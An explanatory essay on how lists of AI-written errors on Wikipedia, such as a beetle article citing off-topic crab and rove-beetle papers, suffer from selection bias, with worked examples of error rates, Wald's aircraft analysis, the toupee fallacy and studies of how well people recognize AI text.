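# Selection bias in judging language models by their visible errors

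## What does a list of AI errors show, and what does it leave out?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Since 2022 people have used them to write for Wikipedia, the volunteer-edited online encyclopedia, and other volunteers have collected mistakes from that text. These collections can't measure how reliable the models are, though many readers treat them as evidence of it, because a measure of reliability also needs a count of the sound text.

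One of these mistakes was in the Wikipedia article on the beetle species *Estola albosignata*. The article once contained AI-written paragraphs citing German and French sources that exist but are off-topic (林, 2026, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*). WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who have searched for and repaired AI-written text on Wikipedia since 2023, uses the case as an example on its main page.

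The beetle exists too. The page *Estola*, in a database of flat-faced longhorned beetles, lists it among 102 species of its genus. The French source, Guinot's *Le genre Leurocyclus Rathbun, 1897 (Crustacea Decapoda Brachyura)* (1984), is a study of South American crabs, based partly on specimens that the ship *Calypso* collected in 1961 and 1962. The German source is a 1970 paper by O. Scheerpeltz, which Asenjo, Irmler and colleagues (2013) list among their references. It is about beetles, but it covers rove beetles, a different family. A reader who glanced at the footnotes would have seen real papers in real journals, in languages that many readers of the English article cannot read well enough to check them.

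The beetle example shows that the next AI-written passage on Wikipedia could be wrong in the same way, so its footnotes are worth checking. It provides almost no evidence about whether the chance of such a fault is one in two or one in two hundred.

### How an error gets onto the list

Most edits to Wikipedia appear as soon as the editor saves them, and any volunteer who happens to look can review them afterwards. The site keeps every earlier version of a page, so a reviewer can trace a doubtful sentence to the edit that added it, then correct it, remove it or raise it with other editors. A volunteer who reads a paragraph, checks the sources and finds nothing wrong usually leaves no record of the check.

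An error can therefore serve as an example only after someone has noticed it, attributed it to a language model and written it down. An error that meets all three conditions is a *visible error*. Many mistakes don't meet them, including some that a person has found and fixed. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, the project's manual, describes editors who repeatedly repaired made-up material in somebody else's AI-written text without knowing where it came from, so their repairs added nothing to the record of AI errors.

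*AI-assisted text* is text that a language model wrote, translated or reworded, whether or not a person then checked it. Two faults in its sourcing are easy to confuse. A *fabricated citation* refers to a source that does not exist. *Failed verification* is Wikipedia's term for a claim that the cited source does not support, as in the beetle article. The difference affects any count of these errors, because a library catalog search exposes a fabricated citation in a minute or so, while finding a failed verification requires reading the source. For the beetle article, that meant reading French and German zoology. The guide accordingly tells volunteers to delete a non-existent reference along with the content that rests on it and, as a separate job, to make sure that the article accurately summarizes the remaining sources.

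### Counting errors, and counting everything else

An *error rate* is the number of errors divided by a *denominator*, the total number of outputs, sound and faulty, from which those errors came. The rate also needs a unit, because errors per claim, per citation, per edit and per article can differ widely for the same text. A list of visible errors provides no denominator and only part of the numerator, because it omits errors that nobody noticed or attributed to AI.

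*Selection bias* is the distortion that arises when the chance of observing something depends on what one is trying to measure. Faulty AI-assisted text is more likely to draw attention than sound AI-assisted text, so a sample of the text people notice overstates how often such text is faulty. A larger sample gathered in the same way has the same bias.

People tend to confuse three fractions when they argue about AI errors. As an invented example, suppose that editors add 1,000 passages to Wikipedia in a month, 100 of them AI-assisted, and volunteers correctly identify 20 of those 100 as AI-assisted.

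| | Passages | Faulty passages | Noticed as AI | Faulty among those noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 100 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Human-written | 900 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The share of AI-assisted text that is faulty is 20 out of 100, or 20%. A person needs this error rate to judge how far to trust such text. The share of faulty text that is AI-assisted is 20 out of 110, or about 18%, which matters to someone working out where most of Wikipedia's mistakes come from. The share of *noticed* AI-assisted text that is faulty is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Volunteers see this last rate in their daily work, and they could not learn from that experience that the rate across all AI-assisted text is 20%.

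In the notation of probability, with F for faulty, A for AI-assisted and N for noticed, the three are P(F | A), P(A | F) and P(F | A and N), where the bar means "given". The first two are connected by Bayes' rule:

P(A | F) = P(F | A) × P(A) / P(F) = 0.20 × 0.10 / 0.11 ≈ 0.18

So the AI share of errors depends on how much AI-assisted text there is, P(A), as well as on how good it is. If the number of AI-assisted passages doubles to 200 and 40 of them are faulty, the AI share of errors rises from 18% to 31%, even though the error rate is the same. The share of noticed AI text that is faulty can also change while the quality of the text stays the same. If volunteers become better at recognizing AI text and spot 25 more passages, all of them sound, that share falls from 75% to 33%.

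The table also shows that human editors wrote 82% of the faulty passages and that AI-assisted text was faulty twice as often as human text. Both findings are true, though they sound like opposites. Only the second bears on reliability, and calculating it requires a *human baseline*, the error rate of comparable human-written text under the same check (here 90 out of 900, or 10%).

Careful people confuse fractions of this kind. The WikiProject AI Cleanup guide cites research in which heavy users of language models could tell whether an article was AI-generated about 90% of the time. The guide concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. The caution is sensible, but the figure also depends on the share of pages that are AI-assisted, which the guide leaves out. If an expert who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of text judged all 1,000 passages above,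 they would correctly tag 90 of the 100 AI-assisted passages and wrongly tag 90 of the 900 human ones, so half of the accusations would be false. For one accusation in ten to be false, half of the passages would have to be AI-assisted. Volunteers look mostly at pages that already seem suspicious, where the AI share is probably much higher than in the encyclopedia as a whole, so one in ten may not be far off, but nobody has counted the AI share of those pages.

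### "This can happen" and "this usually happens"

One confirmed example is enough to prove that a language model can cite a real paper that has nothing to do with the subject, and the beetle article is one. It doesn't matter how the volunteers found it, or whether they were looking for errors. But how they found it matters a great deal for the claim that language models usually cite irrelevant papers, because that claim is about frequency.

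Even a long list of errors does not show how common errors are. Suppose two encyclopedias each have a million AI-assisted passages, of which 2% are faulty in the first and 90% in the second. The first contains 20,000 faulty passages and the second 900,000. Volunteers could list 1,000 appalling examples from either one, and a reader who saw only the lists could not tell which encyclopedia each came from.

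Suppose a person knows nothing about the error rate and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so that the expected rate is 50%. That person then checks *n* passages *drawn at random* and finds *s* of them faulty. By Laplace's rule of succession, the expected rate becomes (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). One faulty passage out of one raises it to 67%, and ten out of ten raise it to 92%. If the ten passages instead come from a list of failures, each was certain to be faulty whether the true rate is 2% or 90%, because the list includes only faulty passages. Evidence that is equally certain at every error rate gives no reason to favor one rate over another, so the expected rate stays at 50% however many examples the list contains.

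A list of errors can still establish a minimum error rate, but not a maximum, if the total number of passages is known. For example, 1,000 distinct faulty passages among a million mean an error rate of at least 0.1%. A record of every passage checked is much more useful than a list of errors alone. The guide recommends looking for AI text by searching Wikipedia for stock phrases such as "stands as a testament". A volunteer who opened every AI-assisted result of such a search, checked each against its sources and recorded the sound ones as well as the faulty ones could calculate an actual error rate, though only for AI text that contains the phrase.

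### "Virtually always fail"

WikiProject AI Cleanup's main page makes a claim about how often language models fail. It says they "virtually always fail to properly source claims and often introduce errors", as quoted by thinkingemote in *Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup*. The sentence was still there after March 2026, when English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against creating content with language models.

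The beetle example can't support that sentence, because it would be an equally good example if models failed nine times in ten or one time in a hundred. A well-sourced AI passage wouldn't refute the sentence either, since "virtually always" allows exceptions. Only a count can show whether the sentence is true, and no one can start counting until the sentence specifies a unit to count.

The failure rate for AI-assisted text depends on whether one counts articles or claims. Suppose that each cited claim has a 10% chance of failing verification, independently of the others. An article with 30 such claims then has a 96% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>). Under those assumptions, it would be fair to write either that AI-assisted articles virtually always contain a failure or that nine in ten of their cited claims are properly sourced. Real errors probably cluster,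 with some articles bad throughout and others clean, which would lower the 96%. Even so, a reader who takes "virtually always" to describe individual claims could think the text is far less reliable than it is.

The phrase "these models" is also vague. It covers everything since 2022, from chatbots that wrote references from memory to current systems that can search the web and open the pages they cite. Kitson (2026) reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that newer models had reduced the problem of fabricated output but that it remained "very, very bad". The claim of improvement is about frequency, and establishing it requires error rates measured in the same way on older and newer models. "Very, very bad" could refer to how often models fabricate or to how much harm a fabrication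 does, and these require different evidence.

The project's sentence is most likely an honest report of what volunteers see. Nearly all the passages that reach them may well have bad sourcing. The sentence would then describe only the AI text that people notice (the 75% in the table), even though it is worded as a claim about language models. It may also be a good working rule, since a volunteer facing a suspicious passage loses little by assuming that the footnotes are wrong until they check out. On either reading, it is not a measurement of how often language models produce bad sourcing.

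### What error lists are good for

The lists are still probably the best tool available for discovering *kinds* of failure. A person who had heard only of fabricated citations would check whether each source exists, and the beetle article would pass that check. Cases like this show that someone has to open the source. In an October 2026 interview that 林 summarizes, the project's co-founder Ellia Lebleu explained that the volunteers now examine edit histories and whether citations support the claims, in addition to looking for stock phrases. Another volunteer has built an AI tool to help find mismatches between claims and sources, though Lebleu said it makes mistakes too.

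Lists can also show how severe a failure can be. One article sourced to a paper on crabs is enough to show that a claim can have no relation to its source. But lists are a poor guide to the typical failure, because the worst cases are the easiest to see. Lebleu acknowledged this in an earlier interview with 404 Media, *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, which credits the founders' knowledge of AI catchphrases with letting them quickly find "some of the most egregious examples".

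A striking case can also prompt someone to count. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how this happened at Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and academics write for Wikipedia. In the first half of 2025, its staff kept finding new text with the marks of a chatbot, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Because other editors can restyle an accurate paragraph, the staff asked whether the text was factually accurate rather than assuming it was wrong. Sage Ross, the chief technology officer, then listed all 3,078 articles that the organization's programs had produced since 2022 and ran each one through a *detector*, software that estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. The detector flagged 178, just under 6%. This is not an error rate, because flagged text may be accurate, but the staff now had a defined set of articles to check.

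Sometimes visible errors justify a fix before anyone has measured how common they are. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* publicized mistakes in articles that translators for the organization OKA had produced with the help of language models. Zimmerman, who answered for OKA, said it was adding a second step, in which translators run each finished draft through a separate model that looks for discrepancies with the original. OKA could decide to add this check without knowing an error rate, but it would need one to support Zimmerman's further remark that initial findings suggest the check is "highly effective". The reporter was doubtful, and pointed to a private school that had used AI to check AI-generated questions, where internal testing found a failure rate of at least 10%. Checking school questions is a different task from checking translations,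 so that figure doesn't show how well OKA's check works. A direct test would run the second model on drafts whose errors people had already identified, then count how many errors it caught and missed, and how often it flagged a correct sentence.

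## How far can selective noticing inflate an apparent error rate?

The amount of inflation depends mainly on the *selection ratio*, which is how many times more likely people are to notice a faulty output than a sound one. If volunteers notice 60% of faulty AI-assisted passages and 3% of sound ones, the ratio is 20.

The calculation is simplest in odds. The odds that a passage is faulty are the number of faulty passages for each sound one, so an error rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Volunteers notice a fraction P(N | F) of the faulty passages and a fraction P(N | S) of the sound ones, where S stands for sound and every term refers to AI-assisted text only. Dividing the noticed faulty passages by the noticed sound ones gives:

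P(F | N) / P(S | N) = [P(F) / P(S)] × [P(N | F) / P(N | S)]

In words, the odds that a noticed passage is faulty equal the true odds times the selection ratio.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI-assisted passages are faulty, and that volunteers correctly judge every passage they notice. They notice 60 of the 100 faulty passages and 27 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 87 passages they notice, 69% are faulty, although the true error rate is 10%. The formula gives the same result, since odds of 1/9 multiplied by 20 are 20/9, which is a probability of 69%. If 500 passages were faulty instead, volunteers noticing at the same rates would notice 300 faulty passages and 15 sound ones, so 95% of what they noticed would be faulty.

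The same calculation for other values gives the share of noticed passages that are faulty:

| True error rate | Selection ratio 1 | Selection ratio 5 | Selection ratio 20 | Selection ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |

The apparent error rate is at most the selection ratio times the true rate, and it comes close to that limit only when errors are rare. With a selection ratio of 20, a true rate of 1% looks about 17 times as high as it is, while a true rate of 50% looks less than twice as high.

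Volunteers therefore can't infer much about the true rate from the share they see unless they also know the selection ratio. If 95% of the AI-assisted passages they notice are faulty, the true rate could be 95% (a ratio of 1), 49% (a ratio of 20) or 16% (a ratio of 100), and the cleanup would feel much the same to them in each case.

### Too high a rate and too low a count

The volunteers in the example found 60 of the 100 errors. Someone who took 60 as the total would miss two-fifths of the errors, and someone who took 69% as the error rate would overstate it almost sevenfold. Both mistakes come from the same 87 passages. So critics and volunteers can both be right when critics say the lists exaggerate how unreliable AI text is and volunteers say the lists show only some of the errors.

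The 40 errors that nobody noticed would probably differ from the 60 on the list. Suppose 60 of the 100 faulty passages contain blatant errors, such as an invented journal, and 40 contain plausible ones, such as a wrong date beside a real source. Volunteers might notice 54 of the blatant errors and 6 of the plausible ones. Blatant errors would then make up 90% of the list but only 60% of the errors in the encyclopedia. A reader who learned from the list what to look for would be badly prepared to spot the errors missing from it.

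*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) measures this kind of mismatch in AI-generated images. It compares 34,675 comments, in which participants explained why they thought an image was AI-generated, with the flaws that the researchers had marked. The most common flaws were functional ones, such as objects that could not work as drawn. They appeared in 58.7% of the images, but participants mentioned them in only 21% of comments. Anatomical flaws, such as malformed hands, appeared in 51.4% of the images, and participants emphasized them more than their prevalence warranted. The percentages are not directly comparable, because comments were optional and a person could stop after naming one flaw, but the most common flaw was clearly not the one that people found most striking. Errors in text may behave differently, since a reader can see a sixth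 finger without looking anything up but usually can't spot a false date that way.

### Why a longer list doesn't help

In early 2021, two very large online surveys estimated how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The survey by Facebook and the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University had about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's had about 75,000. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared their estimates with official vaccination figures and found that by May they were too high by 17 and 14 percentage points, respectively. The surveys still had tiny margins of error, because a margin of error reflects only random variation in sampling, which shrinks as the sample grows, and doesn't account for who chose to respond.

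*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) gives a formula for the error of such a sample:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the size of the whole population and n is the number of cases on record. σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the cases vary, and ρ is the correlation between having the property of interest and being on record. In the example, N is 1,000, n is 87, σ is 0.30 and ρ is 0.607, so the error is 0.607 × 3.24 × 0.30, or 0.59, which is the gap between 10% and 69%.

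Suppose there are 100,000 passages instead of 1,000, and volunteers notice 8,700 of them in the same selective way. N and n have grown by the same factor, so the formula still gives an error of 59 percentage points. But an analyst who mistook the noticed passages for a random sample would now report 69% with a margin of error of about 1 point, compared with about 10 points for 87 passages, so the extra data would make the wrong answer look more certain. The analyst can't use the formula to correct the estimate from the noticed passages alone, because ρ also depends on the unnoticed ones.

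### Counts that rise or fall for other reasons

A count of AI errors can stay level while models improve, or fall without any improvement. The table below starts from the same example and makes one kind of change at a time.

| Change | AI-assisted passages | True error rate | Faulty passages noticed | Faulty among those noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% | 60 | 69% |
| Use doubles and the error rate halves | 2,000 | 5% | 60 | 51% |
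| Volunteers search half as much again | 1,000 | 10% | 90 | 69% |
| Errors become harder to notice | 1,000 | 10% | 20 | 43% |

If use doubles while the error rate halves, volunteers have as many errors to clean up as before, so the count doesn't show that the text has improved. More searching can also raise the count when the models haven't changed. For example, the count rises by half if volunteers notice 90% of faulty passages and 4.5% of sound ones.

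The last row assumes that volunteers notice 20% of faulty passages rather than 60%, perhaps because models now cite real but irrelevant sources instead of inventing them. The count falls by two-thirds, which looks like progress, but readers face as many errors as before and are less likely to be warned about them.

A biased source can still be useful for tracking change if its bias stays the same. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended the Delphi survey on related grounds, arguing that it performed well for its intended goals and that the correlation ρ is a suitable yardstick only for estimating a single figure for a population. If the amount of AI-assisted text and the chance of noticing each kind of passage held steady, a halved error count would mean a halved error rate. Those conditions seem unlikely to hold on Wikipedia, where the cleanup volunteers have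 changed how they search and editors have changed how much they use AI.

Comparisons between groups can also remain accurate. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes selection bias as "fatal for polls, but only sometimes a problem for correlations", and the formula shows why. Suppose that 20% of AI-assisted passages on obscure subjects and 10% of those on familiar subjects are faulty, with a selection ratio of 20 for both. Volunteers would see fault rates of 83% and 69%. Both figures are far too high, but the odds of a fault are still 2.25 times as high for obscure subjects, as in the full set.

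Medical researchers rely on this property when they compare patients who have a disease with people who don't. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the general result for logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to other factors. Selecting cases by outcome doesn't change the estimated effects of those factors, but it shifts the baseline by the logarithm of the selection ratio. Researchers can't recover the baseline without knowing how likely each kind of case was to enter the data. This result holds only if selection depends on the outcome alone. If volunteers spot errors more easily on familiar subjects, so that the ratio there is 50, they would see apparent error rates of 85% for familiar subjects and 83% for obscure ones, and the real difference would disappear.

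### The toupee fallacy

People who distrust AI text often say they can always recognize it. This is an example of the *toupee fallacy*, named after people who think they can always spot a toupee but have spotted only the bad ones.

An early record of the fallacy's name is The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe's *SGU Episode 56* (2006), a podcast in which the host, Steven Novella, answered a letter from a listener, Laurel Kristick. Kristick described an argument in which one person insisted that rich women never wear artificial nails, because she could always spot fake nails and never saw any on the rich women she knew. Someone else compared her to a man who claimed to spot every toupee. Novella called the reasoning circular because the man identifies toupees by how fake they look, so a convincing one can never count as evidence against him. A co-host already used the name, so it is older than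 the episode.

The man's selection ratio in the formula is infinite because he notices some bad toupees and no good ones. All the toupees he notices are therefore bad, whether good ones are rare or make up nine-tenths of the total. In *Hey Professors, AI Is Wearing a Good Toupée*, Rempe-Hiam (2026) argues that professors likewise think AI-written essays are bad because they catch only the bad ones. This is a sound objection to the professors' evidence, but it doesn't establish that good AI essays are common, because professors would also catch only bad essays if there were no good ones.

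Memory may make the problem worse. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) hypothesizes that people mainly remember the times they guessed correctly and don't notice when an image fools them. Finding out whether someone can tell real images from generated ones requires a test with known answers, like the one in that study, which showed each participant 20 images and asked which were real.

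Some people pass such a test. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who often used language models for writing judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one, even though some of the AI text had been paraphrased or reworded to seem human. A confident volunteer may therefore be right about their own skill, but their confidence isn't evidence of it, because someone who missed half of all AI text could feel equally sure.

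### Wald's aircraft

The statistician Abraham Wald worked on a similar problem at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. He wanted to estimate how vulnerable planes were to enemy fire, but he could examine only the planes that came back. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of his wartime memoranda, includes a hypothetical mission of 400 planes. Of these, 240 returned without a hit, 119 returned with 202 hits between them, and 41 did not return.

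| Part of the plane | Share of surface area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

Wald's calculation suggests that the engines needed more protection than the fuselage. A person who looked only at the returning planes might conclude the opposite, because they had twice as many hits on the fuselage as on the engines. Wald first worked out the chance *q* that a plane survives a single hit, assuming that enemy fire caused every loss and that earlier hits did not weaken a plane. If 68 planes returned with one hit and 29 with two, then 68/*q* planes must have taken one hit, 29/*q*² must have taken two, and so on. These numbers have to add up to the 160 planes that were hit, which makes *q* about 85%.

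Wald then assumed that shots landed evenly and compared each part's share of the observed hits with its share of the surface area. Engines had 19.3% of the observed hits and 26.9% of the area, so the chance of surviving an engine hit was 0.193/0.269 × 0.85, or 61%. For the fuselage it was 95%. A plane was therefore about 1.56 times (95/61) as likely to return for inspection after a fuselage hit as after an engine hit, which is the selection ratio. The true odds of a fuselage hit rather than an engine hit were 45 to 35, based on area. Multiplying these odds by 1.56 gives the 2 to 1 seen on the returning planes.

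Wald's data came from returning planes, so it left out the most damaging hits and made engine hits look less dangerous than they were. Collections of AI errors are biased in the opposite direction, because they leave out the sound text and make the models look less reliable than they are.

Wald also had information that a list of AI errors lacks. He knew how many planes had set out, and he could work out the true pattern of hits from surface area or by firing dummy bullets. He pointed out that data from returning planes alone would not be enough. If every hit on them were in one of two areas, either the enemy never hit the other area or every hit there was fatal. Similarly, if every AI-assisted passage that volunteers notice is faulty, either all such text is faulty or nobody notices the sound passages.

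Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no advice about armor in Wald's memoranda, although in the popular story generals wanted to armor the fuselage and Wald told them to armor the engines. Casselman later added a recollection by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, so the core of the story is probably true. According to CNA (1980), the research organization that published the memoranda, analysts applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam Wars.

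### When the bias disappears

If volunteers are equally likely to notice faulty and sound passages, the selection ratio is 1 and there is no bias. Suppose they notice 10 of the 100 faulty passages and 90 of the 900 sound ones. They have missed 90% of the passages, but 10% of those they noticed are faulty, which matches the true rate. Random sampling also avoids this bias, though it leaves some error due to chance. An estimate from 87 passages drawn at random would typically be off by about 3 percentage points, whereas the estimate from the 87 passages that volunteers noticed selectively is off by 59.

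Noticing text by its style can inflate the apparent error rate if style is related to accuracy. An editor who leaves a chatbot's stock phrases in place may also have failed to check the footnotes, so a volunteer who searches for those phrases may find passages that are worse than average. If style and accuracy were unrelated, the volunteer would find faulty and sound passages in their true proportions.

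The bias also nearly disappears when people notice almost every AI-assisted passage. A group that recognizes 99% of the sound ones can't have a selection ratio above 1/0.99, or about 1.01, because it can't notice more than 100% of the faulty ones. The five frequent users who misjudged one article in 300 may be that good, but they were shown every article. Wikipedia's volunteers choose which pages to open, and they may well start with pages that already look wrong.

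## How does cleanup work decide which AI text is seen?

Several people's decisions determine whether a chatbot's reply ends up on a public list of AI errors. An editor decides whether to check the text before posting it. Other volunteers decide which edits to read and which footnotes to open, and someone decides which cases to write up. A faulty passage is usually more likely than a sound one to reach the next stage, so the selection ratio grows along the way.

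The table follows an invented set of 1,000 AI-assisted passages, 100 of them faulty.

| Stage | Faulty passages | Sound passages | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors post the passages | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Someone suspects AI | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Someone opens the sources | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Someone publishes the case | 15 | 1 | 94% |

Here, a faulty passage is 3 times as likely as a sound one to raise suspicion (60% against 20%). Once a passage is suspected, volunteers are 1.5 times as likely to open its sources if it is faulty as if it is sound. Once they have checked it, they are 30 times as likely to publish it if it is faulty. The overall selection ratio, which is how many times as likely a faulty passage is to be published as a sound one, is therefore 3 × 1.5 × 30 = 135.

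Most of the distortion in this example comes from the last stage. Someone reading a log of all 90 checked passages would see an error rate of 33%, which is higher than the true rate but much closer to it than the 94% in the published cases.

### From the chatbot to the public list

The person who uses the chatbot is the first to filter its text. A careful editor checks each claim against its source and corrects or removes the bad ones, so nobody else learns about those errors, and the text that reaches Wikipedia can be better than the model's raw output. A careless editor pastes everything, sometimes including the chatbot's remarks to its user. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, an advice page that WikiProject AI Cleanup maintains, quotes a June 2026 edit summary that included the words "Claude responded: That last sentence is the killer".

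What happens to AI text on Wikipedia depends partly on where editors submit it. Many new editors submit drafts, which volunteers review before they become articles. One reviewer described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*. Many of the examples on the Signs page come from such drafts, perhaps because a reviewer has to read each one.

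Edits to existing articles skip that review, and software helps volunteers choose which ones to inspect. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* describes one such tool, ORES, a machine-learning service that flags potentially problematic edits for human attention. A fluent, neatly footnoted paragraph is probably less likely to be flagged than obvious vandalism. Some people also use AI to make dozens of harmless-looking changes to unrelated articles, because a high edit count gives them more editing rights. If nobody traces those changes, the AI text stays in the articles unreviewed.

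A reader who suspects AI may fix only what looks odd. Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing" asks volunteers not to treat stray boldface or broken formatting as the whole problem, since removing only these "could just make detection harder". Someone who tidies a paragraph but leaves a wrong footnote makes that error less likely to appear on any list of AI errors.

Even opening a source may not quickly show whether it supports the text. In one example on the same page, a passage about the philosopher Edmund Burke cites page 12 of Barry Goldwater's *The Conscience of a Conservative*. The book exists and its subject fits, so a volunteer who checked only the title would have counted the footnote as sound, but a search of an online copy for "Burke" finds nothing.

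Volunteers who decide that a passage is a problem can fix it, tag it or seek its deletion. A fix leaves the old text in the page's history, where few people will look. A tag is more visible, and hundreds of articles carry the warning that they "may incorporate text from a large language model", according to *Wikipedia tightens rules to combat AI generated errors*, which summarizes a *Washington Post* report. The cleanup project also keeps a public list of suspected articles, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. The tags and listings record suspected AI authorship, so counting them doesn't measure the number of errors.

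Fewer cases reach the AI noticeboard, a public page where volunteers can take cleanup they can't finish alone, as 林 explains. Cases are more likely to end up there when the editor added a lot of text or disputes the complaint. Journalists then choose a few cases that will interest their readers.

### How the cues have changed

WikiProject AI Cleanup began after editors on Wikipedia's Discord server noticed in December 2023 that several strange articles had the same verbal habits. Lebleu described this history to *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a French summary that AI agents wrote. The founders suspected AI and tested this by getting ChatGPT to produce similar prose, as Lebleu had earlier told 404 Media.

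| Period | Common cues |
|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | Phrases such as "stands as a testament" and "rich cultural heritage"; closing sections that sum up the article; headings that ask why the subject matters |
| 2025 | Too many groups of three; repeated "not just this, but that" constructions; frequent em dashes |
| October 2026 | Chatbot formatting codes; long, formulaic edit summaries; disclaimers about which sources were available; vague wording such as "associated with"; emphasis on how much coverage a subject has received |

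Early AI phrases were easy to find by searching. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* quotes a 2024 account of volunteers searching for phrases ChatGPT often used, as others had done in scientific journals and Google Books. For example, a June 2023 edit about an Ethiopian district began "Nestled within the breathtaking region of Gonder".

Volunteers need more judgment to use the structural cues of 2025. Lebleu said that a single cue proves nothing and that cues become significant only as they accumulate, so a volunteer has to read the passage. Newer models also write subtler praise of their subjects than older ones did. A volunteer who still relies on the 2023 phrases will probably find mostly text from older models, and its errors may be a poor guide to those of current models.

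The list of signs is also subject to selection bias. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes the project's description of the list as a catalog of patterns "observed over many thousands of instances of AI-generated text". Volunteers had already recognized those instances as AI-generated, so AI text without recognizable signs could not contribute to the catalog.

Edit summaries, the short notes editors write to explain their changes, became one of the main cues for spotting AI text in 2026. According to Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, recent AI summaries tend to give assurances about neutrality and list what the edit left unchanged, such as "preserving the original meaning". People rarely mention what they didn't change, but a chatbot may do so because it is repeating its user's instructions. An editor who uses AI for a paragraph and then types "ce", the usual abbreviation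 for "copy edit", avoids this cue.

Volunteers also look at editors' behavior. Lebleu gave the example of an account that produces five articles of several thousand words each in five minutes. Another cue is flawless grammar in articles from someone whose discussion comments are full of mistakes. The cleanup guide advises volunteers who suspect an editor to check that person's other recent additions. WikiBlame, a tool that traces who added a piece of text, can help.

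This last check can produce a real error rate, but only for editors who attract suspicion. Suppose two editors each add 50 AI-assisted passages. One pastes them in unread and 20 are faulty, while the other checks them first and 2 are faulty. A leftover chatbot phrase exposes the careless editor, so volunteers check all 50 of that person's passages and correctly find an error rate of 40%. The rate for both editors together is 22%, but the volunteers have no reason to look at the careful editor's work.

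According to Le Fil IA, Lebleu said that wholly invented references have become rarer because chatbots can now search for real sources, but that chatbots often misdescribe those sources. Lebleu also said it is extremely common for a citation not to support its claim. Both this remark and the project's phrase "virtually always fail" probably describe only the text that volunteers examine.

### How well people recognize AI text

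Most people do badly when tested on telling AI text from human writing. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman ran six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether a person or a language model had written self-descriptions like those on job, lodging and dating sites. In the main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. They tended to treat contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but these were poor guides.

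A little training doesn't make people much better at recognizing AI text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark and colleagues (2021) asked people to distinguish stories, news articles and recipes written by the language model GPT-3 from those written by humans. Untrained participants performed at chance. Detailed instructions, annotated examples and side-by-side comparisons helped little, and the best of these raised accuracy to only 55%. A 2025 experiment cited in Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing" used excerpts from German theses. Participants correctly identified 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

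People who often use language models recognize AI text much better than people who seldom do. In a 2025 experiment with 150 human and 150 AI articles, the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong only once. The participants received no training or feedback. Their written explanations mentioned typical AI vocabulary, but also qualities such as formality and lack of originality. According to Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, frequent users individually identified 90% of AI texts correctly and mistook 3.3% of human texts for AI. People who seldom used language models did only slightly better than chance.

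Those figures give a better estimate of false accusations than the cleanup guide's single figure of 90%. In the earlier example of 1,000 passages, 100 of them AI-assisted, such an expert would wrongly tag about 30 human passages instead of 90, and one accusation in four would be false instead of one in two. Five experts voting together would do much better, but a Wikipedia volunteer often has to judge alone.

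The results may not carry over to Wikipedia in late 2026. The participants read whole articles, and the AI-generated ones came from models that are now about two years old. A volunteer may see only one reworked paragraph from a newer model. Wikipedia offers a quiz that volunteers can use to test themselves, and it would be useful for them to know about a poor score before they accuse anyone.

### Recognizing AI text is not recognizing an error

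These experiments were about who or what wrote a text, not whether it was true. Someone could correctly identify every AI article without knowing which ones contained mistakes.

Two strange citations described on Wikipedia's advice page Signs of AI writing show how easily other errors can be mistaken for AI errors. In December 2023, someone used a chatbot to write about computers that help people with brain injuries. The text cited a chemistry paper about the enzyme carbonic anhydrase. That paper is record 3 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and the chatbot had probably turned "third source" into a link to record 3. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, Wikipedia's list of Disney television films cited PubMed record 9, a paper about rat livers. The advice page warns that such citations generally aren't AI errors, but a volunteer who found this one today without checking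 its date might well add it to a list of AI failures.

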